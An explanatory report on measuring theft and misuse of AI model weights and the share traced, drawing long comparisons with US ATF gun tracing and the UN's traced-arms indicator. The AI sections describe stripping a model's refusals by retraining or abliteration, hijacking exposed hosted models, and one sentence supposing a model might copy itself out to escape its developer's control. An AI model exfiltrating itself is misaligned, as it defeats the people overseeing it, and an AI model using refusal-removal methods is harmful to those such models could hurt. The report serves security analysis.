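# Measuring the Theft and Misuse of AI Model Weights, and How Often Misuse Is Traced

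## What counts as theft, misuse and tracing

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. A developer starts with a network of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, feeds it a vast quantity of text, images or code, and runs an automatic procedure that adjusts the numbers until the network gives useful output. The file of final numbers is, for most practical purposes, the model, because anyone who holds it can run, alter and copy it. Theft here means taking that file without permission, and misuse means using a model to commit a crime or do other serious harm. Either can happen without the other. A rival firm could steal weights and use them for ordinary office work, and a fraudster could use a model that its developer gave away. Theft and misuse therefore have to be kept separate when counting them or measuring how often investigators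 trace them to a source.

### What the holder of the weights can do

Model weights are large but portable files. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, put the weights of the most capable models in the terabytes. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026, and its description of the model, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (the learned numbers). A commenter on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, gave the size as 1.54 terabytes and said Moonshot stores the weights at 4 bits each. That roughly matches the parameter count, since 2.8 trillion numbers at half a byte each take up 1.4 terabytes. An ordinary portable drive can hold the files, and a one-gigabit connection can transfer them in about three and a half hours. RAND's researchers still thought the size helped defenders, because a transfer of terabytes is easier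 to notice than the loss of a model's architecture (the layout of the network), which an engineer can memorise.

Weights contain nearly everything the developer paid for. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs to know the architecture, which may be possible to infer from the file, and needs enough hardware, which is an obstacle for the largest models. The same Hugging Face commenter disputed that 640 gigabytes of graphics memory could run Kimi K3.

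Weights are also a single digital file that an outsider either has or does not have, so thefts of weights could at least in principle be counted. Thefts of an AI company's other secrets are harder to count. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observed in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that know-how about building models sits in code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can give some of it away.

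People normally use a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps, by sending requests over the internet to the developer's computers, which run the model and return an answer. The developer can log each request, filter both the request and the answer, and close the user's account. CBS News explained in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that this is part of how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found uses that could support biological weapons development, and banned and reported the accounts. A thief who runs the stolen weights on their own machine sends the developer nothing to log, has no account to close, and avoids the filters, which are separate programs on the developer's servers.

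A copied model file keeps one safeguard, the training that makes the model refuse certain requests. This protection is weak because a holder can retrain the model on harmful examples or remove the refusals with a technique called abliteration. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", though many may be variants of the same few originals. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that someone who removes a stolen model's refusals can also distribute the unrestricted version at scale.

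Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, concluded in an interview that almost nothing stands in the way of abuse once someone has the weights (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, removing harmful material from the training data can resist malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. OpenAI also reported that its open-weight gpt-oss models stayed below its thresholds for high capability even after such retraining. These precautions are meant for models that developers plan to publish, so a closed model whose developer relied on filters and bans may have much less of this protection if its weights leak or are stolen.

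### Five events that news reports run together

*Theft* means that someone with no right to hold the weights copies them. In a *leak*, someone the developer allowed to hold the weights passes them on or publishes them. In an *open release*, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and the result is called an open-weight model. *Distillation* trains one model on the outputs of another, which copies abilities without copying the weights. A later section covers distillation campaigns. An intruder *uses a hosted model through stolen credentials* when they get hold of a password, an access key or an unprotected server and send requests to the model without moving it.

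| Event | Are the weights in new hands? | Who can still see the use? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Yes | The thief, and anyone who rents him machines |
| Leak | Yes, and in anyone's hands after publication | Each holder sees only his own use |
| Open release | Yes, with the developer's consent | Each holder sees only his own use |
| Distillation | No; the copier trains new weights | The developer sees the questions put to its model, but not what the new model does later |
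| Stolen credentials | No | The host, if it keeps logs |

Even specialists use the word "stolen" loosely. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that looks for AI models left open on the internet and uses them to plan break-ins. The security firm Symantec captured the tool's instructions with a decoy server, which logged more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them probes for models or attempts to use stolen keys. Symantec's researchers wrote of "the stolen model", although the attackers had not taken any weights. They had gained computing time, anonymity and freedom from account bans.

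In LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, Google analysts describe an underground market in such access, where sellers offer accounts with the leading AI companies at discounts of up to 97 percent. Some promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account. That promise would be pointless if providers never caught anyone, and someone who holds the weights doesn't need it. Hijacking can also lead to theft. More companies now run specially adapted models on their own servers, and an intruder on such a server might use the model there or copy the file. A news report that "hackers hijacked an AI model" could describe either.

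The number of recorded thefts depends on whether leaks count as theft. In 2024 RAND knew of at least one leak, and arguably a second, that had irreversibly released a leading model of its day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both statements can be true because the people who leaked the files had permission to hold them. In an interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo described the two cases: Meta had been giving its LLaMA model to nearly anyone who asked, and an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral uploaded the model known as Miqu. The 2022 break-in at the company NovelAI, which a later section discusses, is harder to reconcile with a finding of no confirmed thefts.

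Once model weights are public, a leak differs from an open release mostly in its legal status. A hosting site can remove the file, which deters casual users, but nobody can recall the copies that others have saved.

### Four levels of tracing

*Tracing* means following a recovered item back through records to the point where it left lawful possession. *Attribution* means naming the person or group responsible for a theft or misuse. An investigation involving an AI model can produce four separate findings: which model it was, which copy of that model, who let the copy out, and who misused it. Investigators can establish one of these without being able to establish the next.

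Suppose a developer called Alder lends a closed model to 40 research partners, and a copy turns up on a file-sharing site. A gang downloads it, trains it to stop refusing harmful requests, and uses it to write thousands of messages posing as a bank. Several hundred pensioners lose their savings. Police seize a server the gang had rented and find a file of weights on it.

- *Which model?* Alder compares the file with its own weights. Apart from small changes that fit the gang's retraining, the numbers agree. This level is solved.
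- *Which copy?* If Alder sent the same file to every partner, the inquiry stops here with 40 candidates. Suppose instead that Alder planted a different mark in each copy and that the mark survived the retraining. It leads to partner number 17, a university laboratory.
- *Who let it out?* Twelve people at the laboratory reached the weights through one shared login. The records show that somebody copied the file one night in March, but not who. This level stays unsolved.
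- *Who misused it?* The bank follows the money to an account holder, and a court convicts her. She found the model on a public site and has no idea who put it there.

A newspaper could fairly call the case solved even though Alder could fairly say that nobody had explained the leak. The findings also do not depend on one another in a strict order. If the police had found the messages but no server, the court might still have convicted the fraudster without anyone learning which model she had used.

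Some levels don't apply to some events. With an open-weight model, the developer released the weights on purpose and every download is the same file, so only the model and the misuser are left to identify. With stolen credentials, the weights never left, so the useful things to identify are the account used and the intruder. A statistic that mixes these cases with thefts and leaks would be hard to interpret.

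### The traced share and its missing denominator

The traced share is a fraction:

traced share = cases traced ÷ cases counted

The traced share means little without specifying what the denominator counts (thefts, leaks, or misuses of a given kind) and what level of tracing the numerator requires. Suppose investigators count 50 frauds run on leaked models in a year, and identify the model in 30 of them and the person who leaked it in 2. The traced share is 60 percent if tracing means identifying the model, and 4 percent if it means identifying the leaker.

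A larger problem is that "cases counted" may be a small part of the cases that occurred. If criminals in fact ran 1,000 such frauds that year, investigators identified the model in 3 percent of them and the leaker in 0.2 percent. In general,

share of all cases traced = (cases traced ÷ cases counted) × (cases counted ÷ all cases)

and nobody knows the last factor. Nor is it safe to assume that the uncounted cases resemble the counted ones. A case usually enters the count because somebody recovered evidence, such as a server or a file, and the same evidence makes tracing easier. The share among counted cases will therefore tend to flatter the investigators. It can also fall when their work improves, if they start to detect more of the difficult cases. A later section looks at ways of estimating what goes undetected.

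This problem is much smaller for physical goods. The owner of a stolen gun can notice that it is missing and report its serial number. Only one person can carry the gun at a time, and when the police seize it, nobody else has it. Copying a file leaves the original in place and working. The thief can make more copies at almost no cost, so one theft can supply any number of misuses, and seizing one copy does not affect the others.

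Even the victims are therefore unsure how many thefts have occurred. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to a Russian group, the intruders had about 14 months of undetected access to selected networks, and Nevo said that outsiders still do not fully know what they copied. The intruders were not after model weights, but as in weight theft, they copied files and left the originals in place. Developers word their statements to allow for this uncertainty. When US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with planting a recording device, the company said that it had "no indications" that he had taken weights, as reported in The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). Even if a developer finds no signs of copying in its logs, it cannot rule out that a copy exists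 elsewhere.

The number of misuses is just as uncertain, for a different reason. A fraudulent message does not identify the model that wrote it, and the victim may not suspect that a model was involved. When the criminal runs the model on their own hardware, no company has a record of the request.

### Who would steal weights, and why many would keep quiet

RAND sorted possible attackers into five classes by resources, from an amateur with up to $1,000 to a state that spends a billion dollars on one operation. The section on break-ins covers the security levels matched to these classes. Nevo said that attackers at the lower end are usually motivated by money and amusement. Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which he calls hastily written, lists other motives. A thief might want to do surveillance or weapons work with a model that has no safeguards. He might sell the file to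 a government, or publish it because he believes models should be open. A state that lags in AI might want a rival's unreleased model to speed up its own research. Banerjee adds that a model might copy itself out to escape its developer's control.

He thought the obvious commercial plan, selling the public access to the stolen model, was a poor one. The original developer has more hardware and lower costs, so it could undercut the thief. It could also recognise its own model, for example by training it to respond to a secret phrase and then typing that phrase into the suspect service. The developer can't run this test if the thief keeps the model private.

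States have other reasons to keep a theft secret. Exposure would damage the state's diplomatic relations and prompt AI companies to tighten their security, which could prevent a second theft. A state that uses a stolen model in its own laboratories also loses none of the benefit by keeping quiet. Some other thieves have to reveal what they took, such as activists who publish the weights or extortionists who must tell the victim what they hold.

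Known cases will therefore lean towards amateurs, leakers and people who wanted attention, and the thefts with the largest consequences may be the least likely to be counted. Nevo also said in his interview that defenders see tens of thousands of attacks a year from the two lowest classes of attacker and understand them well, but that uncertainty about the most capable attackers is huge. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought ordinary good practice would stop even the best state operations, which Nevo considered clearly wrong. Others thought nothing would stop them, which he considered somewhat overstated.

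## Crime guns in the United States

For guns, the United States has both a count of cases and records for tracing each one, which are needed to calculate the share traced. Federal law requires a serial number on every gun that a licensed company makes or imports, and a written record of every gun that a licensed dealer buys or sells. When police recover a gun that may have been used in a crime, they can ask the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) to find its buyer. ATF set up its National Tracing Center for this purpose in 1972, according to its *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)* (2023). The centre traces guns only for criminal investigations, and ATF publishes how many traces reach a buyer and why the rest fail.

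### One trace, step by step

Suppose police in Ohio arrest a robbery suspect and find a 9mm pistol in his car. An officer enters the pistol's maker, model, calibre and serial number in eTrace, an ATF website that received 91 percent of trace requests in 2021. ATF's *National Tracing Center* (2023) describes the steps that follow.

Staff at the centre first check the description against reference tables, because about 30 percent of requests misidentify the gun, a mistake they can usually correct. They then look for the pistol in the centre's existing records, such as earlier traces, dealers' theft reports and reports of people who bought several handguns at once. A match can make the rest of the trace unnecessary.

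Without a match, they contact the manufacturer, which looks up the serial number and names the wholesaler that took the pistol. The wholesaler names a shop, which finds its Form 4473, the sales form with the buyer's details. The centre then passes the buyer's name to the police in Ohio. Some makers and wholesalers let the centre search their electronic records by serial number, which it did more than 310,000 times in 2021. Much of the remaining work has been old-fashioned. WUTC's *The Low-Tech Way Guns Get Traced* (2013) described contractors in Martinsburg, West Virginia, pursuing one trace after another by telephone.

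If the shop has closed, the centre has to find the sale in the shop's old records. Closed dealers' records helped to complete 53 percent of the 7.6 million requests that ATF processed from 2000 to 2021. The centre scans these records, but at the end of 2021 it still had 47 million pages to scan. A programme manager there told NBC Chicago that closed dealers were sending six to eight million records a month.

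Each step relies on a legal duty, and most of the duties come from the Gun Control Act of 1968.

| Mark or record | Who must provide it | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number on the frame or receiver (the part that houses the firing mechanism), with maker, calibre and any model name | Manufacturer or importer | Gun Control Act |
| Importer's name, city and state, and the country of origin | Importer | Gun Control Act |
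| Entry for every gun acquired or passed on, with date and other party | Every licensed company or dealer | Gun Control Act |
| Form 4473, with the retail buyer's details | Dealer | ATF form under the Act's record rules |
| Answer to a trace request within 24 hours | Every licensed company or dealer | Added by Congress in 1994 |
| Report of two or more handguns sold to one person within five business days | Dealer | Gun Control Act |
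| Report of a theft or loss within 48 hours of discovery | Every licensed company or dealer | Gun Control Act |
| All sales records, within 30 days of closing | Dealer leaving the business | Gun Control Act and ATF regulations |

### How many traces reach a buyer

US police asked ATF to trace 1,922,577 guns recovered between 2017 and 2021, and ATF traced 77 percent of them to a purchaser. ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024) gives the yearly figures up to 2021, and ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* extends them to 2023.

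| Year of recovery | Guns submitted | Traced to a purchaser | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 337,903 | 252,345 | 74.7% |
| 2018 | 354,195 | 269,363 | 76.0% |
| 2019 | 365,937 | 278,313 | 76.1% |
| 2020 | 404,518 | 317,339 | 78.4% |
| 2021 | 460,024 | 365,501 | 79.5% |
| 2022 | 521,559 | 413,618 | 79.3% |
| 2023 | 515,121 | 411,207 | 79.8% |

The crime analyst Asher (2026), in *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story*, found that the share had passed 80 percent once he added the figures for 2025. ATF usually publishes its annual figures in October or November, but it did not publish those for 2024 until the middle of 2026.

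ATF also publishes a higher figure, the completion rate, which is easy to mistake for this one. It was 84 percent for requests received in 2021, up from 67 percent in 2000. ATF counts a trace as complete once it has confirmed the maker or importer, even if nobody finds a buyer, and the denominator includes duplicate requests and guns recovered abroad. ATF credits the rise partly to better descriptions from police and partly to the passage of time, because guns from before the 1968 Act fell from almost 12 percent of requests to about 3 percent. The share of cases traced can therefore rise simply because fewer of them are hard to trace.

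The share of guns for which ATF found a purchaser varies considerably by place. In 2017–2021 it was 88.3 percent for guns from Milwaukee and 57.9 percent for those from San Diego. Among the states, Wisconsin had the highest share at 84.8 percent and Hawaii the lowest at 60.1 percent. Older guns may account for part of the difference. Four of the five states with the lowest shares (Hawaii, Connecticut, New York and New Jersey) were also among the five where traced guns had typically gone longest between sale and recovery. The exception was California, which had the second-lowest share.

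ATF gives these reasons for the 439,716 guns that it could not trace to a purchaser in 2017–2021:

| Reason | Guns | Share of all guns submitted | Share of guns without a purchaser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police gave incomplete or invalid information | 137,765 | 7.2% | 31% |
| Dealer's record missing | 95,395 | 5.0% | 22% |
| Made before 1968, or otherwise too old | 65,945 | 3.4% | 15% |
| Serial number partial, incomplete or obliterated | 48,601 | 2.5% | 11% |
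| Traced to a government body, police force or the military | 25,904 | 1.3% | 6% |
| Other | 66,106 | 3.4% | 15% |

Incomplete or invalid gun descriptions stopped nearly three times as many traces as damaged serial numbers did, and missing dealer records stopped about twice as many. Removing the serial number is still a fairly effective way to prevent a trace. ATF received 204,387 trace requests for guns with obliterated numbers between 2000 and 2021 and traced 28 percent of them. The share traced fell from 34 percent in 2000 to 23 percent in 2021.

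The 25,904 guns traced to a government body count as failures, even though the trace found a lawful holder. Counting them as successes would raise the five-year share from 77 to 78 percent. The choice of what counts as a failure matters much more for guns that foreign police recover. ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered Outside the United States and Traced by Law Enforcement* reports that only 27 percent of 165,874 guns were traced to a US purchaser. But 35,926 of those guns had never entered the United States, and American companies had lawfully exported another 16,429 to foreign dealers, so neither group had an American retail buyer for ATF to find. Excluding both groups would raise the share to about 39 percent without any change in the investigators' work.

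### Time to crime

A trace that identifies the buyer also gives the date of sale. *Time to crime* is the time between a gun's last known sale by a licensed dealer and its recovery by police. For guns recovered in 2017–2021, the median was 1,293 days, or about three and a half years. Police recovered a quarter of these guns within one year of sale.

ATF treats a time to crime under three years as a possible sign of trafficking. Someone who buys a pistol for his own protection will usually keep it for years. A straw purchaser, who buys a gun for someone else, hands it over at once, and it may turn up at a crime scene within months. If several such guns are traced to one buyer or shop, investigators have a reason to investigate that buyer or shop.

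The inference is weak for a single gun, because a thief could have taken it from an honest buyer a week after the sale. ATF therefore compared the ages of crime guns with the ages of guns in general. Thieves rarely know how old a gun is before they take it, so if most crime guns were stolen, their ages should roughly match those of all guns sold in past years. But guns sold in 2022 made up 22 percent of the traced guns police recovered in 2023, compared with 6.7 percent of estimated sales between 2003 and 2022. ATF concluded that people who divert guns without stealing them are a prominent source of crime guns.

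Old guns are harder to trace, so this comparison tends to overstate the share of crime guns that were sold recently. But ATF traced about 80 percent of the guns recovered in 2023. Even if none of the untraced guns had been sold in 2022, guns sold that year would still make up nearly 18 percent of all those recovered, well over twice their share of sales.

Changes over time are harder to interpret. The share of traced guns with a time to crime under one year rose from 20 percent in 2019 to 32 percent in 2021, then fell back to 20 percent in 2023. Asher links the rise to the many guns Americans bought in 2020 and 2021. When more new guns are in circulation, more new guns will turn up in crimes, whether or not trafficking has increased.

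Time to crime also overstates how long a gun took to reach its first crime, because police may not recover the gun until some time after that crime. ATF can sometimes correct for this by using a national database of cartridge case images to link shootings to a particular gun. In ATF's *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms*, the median time from sale to first shooting was 851 days for pistols linked to a shooting, 238 days less than the median time to crime for pistols.

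### The buyer and the offender

A successful trace usually ends at the gun's first retail buyer, who is seldom the person police found with it. Of the 824,823 guns that ATF traced to a purchaser in 2022 and 2023, only 13 percent were in the purchaser's possession, while 56 percent were in someone else's and 31 percent had no known possessor. The guns found with their purchasers were about 10 percent of all those police submitted for tracing in those two years. In these cases, police had already identified the possessor, and possession alone does not prove that the person fired the gun.

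So the same records give a traced share of 80 percent if the aim is to find the first buyer and 10 percent if the aim is to find the possessor. Police can still ask the first buyer whether they sold the gun, gave it away, lost it or bought it for someone else, and the answer may lead to the next holder. After the first buyer, there may be no records. Federal law does not require people who sell guns at gun shows to keep records unless they are in the business of dealing. A new record is certain only if the gun passes through a licensed shop again. ATF used records of such resales, which can identify a more recent buyer, to complete nearly 6 percent of requests in 2021.

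The denominator is also imperfect. ATF warns that not every gun used in crime is traced and not every traced gun was used in crime. Police never find many of the guns that criminals keep or throw away, and police forces differ in the share of recovered guns they submit for tracing. Conversely, Asher notes that the largest categories of traced guns since 2012 include weapons that police simply found. Nearly 10 percent of traces follow a violent crime and another 7 percent a narcotics offence. ATF says that traced guns are not a random sample, but accepts that they can represent local crime guns where a police force traces every gun it recovers.

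National totals can therefore rise because crime rises or because more police agencies take part. The number of agencies using eTrace grew from 6,832 in 2017 to 8,782 in 2021, and ATF later counted more than 10,300. The number of guns submitted rose by 36 percent over the same 2017–2021 period, but these figures cannot be used to work out how much of that rise came from more crime.

### Guns without numbers, and guns stolen from dealers

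People can also make guns at home, often from parts they order online, without adding a serial number. ATF calls these *privately made firearms*, and they are widely known as ghost guns. No manufacturer has a record of the finished gun and no dealer has a sales form for it, so ATF cannot trace it in the normal way.

Police submitted 1,629 suspected ghost guns in 2017 and 19,273 in 2021. ATF attributes the rise to greater criminal use and to police learning to recognise and report them. It sent guidance to every eTrace user in September 2020 and trained more than 1,700 police staff in 2021. ATF thinks the figures are probably still far too low. Some home-made guns carry counterfeit serial numbers, or parts with markings that look like serial numbers. An officer may mistake these for genuine serial numbers and send investigators after a false lead.

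Everytown Research (2026), part of a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, cites an ATF total of 92,702 ghost guns for 2017–2023 and says this is 4 percent of the crime guns that police recovered and traced. Police submitted 2,959,257 guns in those years, so the share of all submissions is nearer 3 percent. The 4 percent figure fits a denominator of the 2,307,686 guns that ATF traced to a purchaser. A rule that took effect in August 2022 required licensed dealers to put serial numbers on any ghost guns they took into stock, so that those guns could be traced. The requirement did not apply to guns that never passed through a dealer.

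A gun stolen from a shop has a serial number but no retail buyer for a trace to identify. Dealers must report such thefts, and their reports supply some of the missing information. Dealers reported 472,820 guns stolen or missing from their stock between 2000 and 2021, and ATF completed 43,001 traces with the help of those reports. Roughly one in eleven of the missing guns had turned up in a trace, or somewhat fewer if police traced some guns more than once. The rest may be held by criminals, kept by collectors or discarded.

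ATF linked 14,605 of the guns recovered in 2017–2021, less than 1 percent, to thefts and losses from dealers or during shipping. Americans reported more than a million guns stolen in those years, over 95 percent of them from private owners. When police recover a gun stolen from a private owner, a successful trace normally leads to that owner or an earlier buyer. ATF counts the gun as traced even though the trace doesn't identify the thief.

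### The ban on a central register

Congress has prevented ATF from building a national register of guns and their owners, which would let police look up a serial number in seconds. The Firearm Owners Protection Act of 1986 restricted the dealer records that ATF could receive and keep, and in 2012 Congress permanently barred ATF from spending money to centralise the records that dealers hold. ATF may scan the records of closed shops and make the images searchable by serial number, but not by name. Staff still had about 28,000 boxes of records to process when a reporter visited for WTHR's *Tracing firearms*.

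Gun rights groups fear that a register would lead to confiscation, because the government would know who owned each gun. Writing for Everytown, Parsons (2026) rejects this argument in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, pointing to four federal provisions that already forbid a register. Her opponents could reply that destroying the records would prevent anyone from searching them even if Congress repealed those provisions. But a register would probably have saved many of the 95,395 traces that failed because a dealer's record was missing, though it would not have helped when police described the gun wrongly.

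The dispute now includes how long records should be kept. Before 1985, dealers had to keep them until they went out of business. The requirement changed to 20 years in 1985, then back to the life of the business in 2022. In spring 2026, ATF proposed letting dealers and manufacturers destroy records after 20 or 30 years. ATF would also destroy closed dealers' records 20 or 30 years after receiving them. It argued that this would reduce storage and ease fears of a gun register, and that old records mattered less over time. Older guns make up a falling percentage of traces, and many have been resold privately since their first sale. Parsons answered that even a small percentage amounts to 30,000 to 50,000 trace requests a year.

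ATF's earlier figures support her number. Of the guns that ATF traced to a purchaser in 2017–2021, 12.9 percent, or about 38,000 a year, had last been sold, as far as ATF knew, more than 20 years earlier. If every sales record had disappeared after 20 years, ATF would have traced about 67 percent of guns in that period instead of 77 percent. The actual loss would be smaller under the 30-year option. It would also appear more slowly for closed dealers' records, because the retention period for those starts only when ATF receives them.

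### Who may see the trace data

Since 2003, Congress has attached conditions to ATF's budget that restrict trace data to law enforcement. These conditions, called the Tiahrt Amendments after Kansas congressman Todd Tiahrt, still let ATF publish totals of the kind used above, but not the records behind them. The restrictions also affect gun owners. ATF told them in a brochure that, because of a law passed in December 2004, it could no longer help them look up their own purchases in a closed shop's records.

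Outsiders can use the records to identify particular dealers. According to Salon's *How Trump reversed Biden’s crackdown on gun trafficking* (2026), data had shown for years that a small fraction of dealers sold a large share of the guns used in shootings. If police trace 25 or more guns to a shop in a year, each with a time to crime of three years or less, ATF can send the shop a "Demand Letter 2". The letter requires the shop to report the used guns it acquires. These reports helped to trace 190,598 guns between 2000 and 2021. ATF paused the programme in 2025.

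The campaign group Brady sued ATF in June 2026 to obtain the letters, as KIOS's *Gun control group sues ATF over records release* (2026) reported. Brady argues the public needs them to judge how the government regulates the largest sellers of crime guns. ATF had refused to release them, citing personal privacy and commercial confidentiality. Mayors Against Illegal Guns, a coalition led by the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, had earlier lobbied Congress unsuccessfully to lift the restrictions.

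The gun industry's trade association, NSSF, says that only police conducting a genuine investigation should see trace data. It has also said that the letter programme shames shops for crimes they had no part in. This second objection has some merit, because a trace to a shop does not prove wrongdoing, and a shop that sells more guns will have more of them traced even if it follows every rule. Dividing each shop's traced guns by its total sales would address much of the objection, but outsiders generally have neither figure.

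## The United Nations measure of traced weapons

The United Nations measures the share of seized, found or surrendered arms for which a competent authority, such as the police, has traced or otherwise established the illicit origin or context. It hopes to calculate this share for every country. The share is indicator 16.4.2 of the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted in 2015 as aims for 2030. It is the official measure of progress on the promise in target 16.4 to reduce illicit arms flows significantly.

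### What goes into the fraction

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) are jointly responsible for the indicator, and their *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) gives the official definitions. "Arms" covers small arms and light weapons, from pistols and shotguns to portable anti-aircraft missile launchers. An arm counts as *seized* only if the authorities took it because of a suspected crime, so a pistol confiscated over a lapsed licence doesn't count. It is *found* if the authorities come across it outside a planned investigation and it has no apparent owner. It is *surrendered* if someone hands it over willingly, for instance in an amnesty.

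To establish the illicit origin, the authorities must identify the *point of diversion*: when, where or how the weapon passed from lawful to unlawful hands. They trace the weapon to its last legal record, which names the last lawful holder. This may take requests to several countries. This search goes further than ATF's traces, which usually stop at the first retail buyer.

The UN's questionnaire sorts weapons into seven groups:

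| Group | What the authorities know |
|---|---|
| A | The holder had no right to the weapon, and it appears in the national register, for example as lost or stolen |
| B | A trace led to a foreign register and identified the point of diversion |
| C | An authority established the point of diversion in some other way |
| D | A trace failed for lack of information |
| E | A trace is still under way |
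| F | Nobody started a trace |
| G | Nobody recorded whether the weapon had marks |

The definition works out as:

indicator 16.4.2 = (A + B + C) ÷ (A + B + C + D + E + F + G)

The definition includes the words "or established" because of Group C. UNODC and UNODA give intelligence as an example of another way to establish a weapon's origin. If a smuggler confessed to buying a crate of rifles from a particular army depot, for example, the police could count the rifles as successes without consulting any register. The definition sets no standard of proof for such findings.

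Group A can also require little work, since a match in the national register may take seconds. But a match is possible only if the country has a register and the gun is in it. *Measuring the Scope and Scale of Illicit Arms Trafficking* (Vázquez del Mercado, Scaturro and Goodwin, 2025) cites an estimate that civilians held 857 million firearms in 2017, of which 12 percent were registered.

The fraction omits weapons known to have no usable marks, such as home-made guns and guns with erased serial numbers. UNODC and UNODA exclude them because they are very hard to trace and information on them is scarce. An illegally made gun's point of diversion is its manufacture, so police who raid a secret workshop may know exactly where its guns came from. The indicator still excludes those guns if they have no marks.

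### Marks, records and requests between states

The indicator relies on states marking weapons, keeping records and answering one another's questions. Two agreements set out these duties. The UN Firearms Protocol of 2001 is a treaty binding the states that join it. The International Tracing Instrument of 2005 is a political commitment that governments adopted under an earlier UN plan, the Programme of Action on small arms.

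A unique mark normally gives the maker's name, the country or place of manufacture and a serial number. A state may instead use simple geometric symbols with a code, as long as every other state can identify the country of manufacture from them. Under the Firearms Protocol, making a gun without marking it is illicit manufacture, and moving improperly marked guns from one member state to another is illicit trafficking.

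The agreements differ on how long to keep records. The period is ten years under the Firearms Protocol and indefinite under the Programme of Action, according to *Small Arms and Light Weapons Flows and Transfer Controls*, a review by Giezendanner, Costa and colleagues (2026) for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Ten years is short for weapons that can work for many decades. Vázquez del Mercado and colleagues report that many of the 30,000 M-16 rifles the United States sent to El Salvador's authorities during the civil wars of the late twentieth century are still in circulation, and that gangs have used them.

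They also cite estimates that the small arms bought in a year equal about 1 percent of those already in circulation. At that rate, guns bought in the past decade make up about a tenth of the total. A state that destroyed its records after ten years could therefore lose track of most of the guns still in circulation that it had sold or licensed. The effect on criminal cases would probably be smaller, since guns used in crime are often fairly new, at least in the United States.

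States must also name a contact point and share information. The Tracing Instrument adds a framework for cooperation on individual traces. According to UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2025* (2025), 21 countries gave figures for the tracing requests they exchanged in 2022 and 2023:

| | Requests sent abroad | Requests received from abroad |
|---|---|---|
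| Number over two years | 1,740 | 799 |
| Answered | 81% | 70% |
| Led to a match | 62% | 12% |

The report does not explain why requests sent abroad were five times as likely to produce a match. The two columns involve different partner countries, and a government may send requests only when it has good reason to think a particular country can help. Either way, answers are much more common than matches, so a high response rate is weak evidence that tracing works.

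### One set of seizures, three traced shares

Suppose police seize 1,000 guns in a year. Of these, 600 have readable marks. The police submit 400 of the marked guns for tracing, and 300 traces succeed.

| Denominator | Guns | Traced share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All guns seized | 1,000 | 30% | How often police learn where a seized gun came from |
| Guns with readable marks | 600 | 50% | How often they learn this when the gun is traceable |
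| Guns submitted for tracing | 400 | 75% | How often a trace succeeds once police ask for one |

Both figures are accurate, so a government that wanted to look good could report 75 percent and its critics could cite 30. ATF's figure of about 80 percent, like the 75 percent here, covers only guns submitted for tracing.

If the police had recorded the other 400 guns as unmarked, the UN's figure would be 300 ÷ 600, or 50 percent. If they had failed to note whether 200 of those guns had marks, the 200 would count as failures, and the figure would be 300 ÷ 800, or 37.5 percent. If intelligence had instead revealed the origin of 60 marked guns that nobody submitted for tracing, the figure would be 360 ÷ 600, or 60 percent. All three figures are compatible with the same 1,000 seizures and 300 successful traces.

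The rule for unknown marks gives police a reason to keep better notes. It also tempts them to classify a hard-to-trace gun as unmarked, because unmarked guns are left out of the calculation.

### What countries have reported

UNODC began sending out its questionnaire on illicit arms flows in 2018. By 2023, 115 states had answered at least once, but only 29 had given data relevant to the indicator. Coverage has since improved somewhat. Our World in Data's *Proportion of seized, found or surrendered arms* (2026), which describes a copy of the UN series from July 2026, lists 43 countries. They include Brazil, Germany, Kenya, Mexico and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, despite its large tracing system.

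The UN Statistics Division's 2025 report gives a global average of 42 percent, based on data from 33 states for 2016 to 2023. National registers accounted for 24 of the 42 percentage points and foreign registers for 9. The remaining 9 points presumably represent weapons whose origins authorities established by other means. If so, about a fifth of the successes did not involve a completed trace.

Values vary widely between and within regions. Every country that seized more than 10,000 firearms a year on average was below 42 percent, and most of these countries are in Latin America and the Caribbean. Among countries with few seizures, values ranged widely. In Northern America and Europe, seven of the thirteen countries with data were below the average.

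The 42 percent is a simple average of countries' rates, so a country that seized 50 guns counts as much as one that seized 50,000. If one country traces 90 of 100 seized guns and another traces 1,000 of 10,000, the average of their rates is 50 percent, although only 11 percent of all the guns were traced. UNODC and UNODA's method for calculating a global figure divides the total number of guns traced by the total number seized. Because the countries with the most seizures had below-average rates, that method would probably have given a figure well below 42 percent.

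An earlier UN analysis found that authorities had established the origin in 28 percent of cases. That figure came from only 14 states, so the rise to 42 percent does not show that tracing improved.

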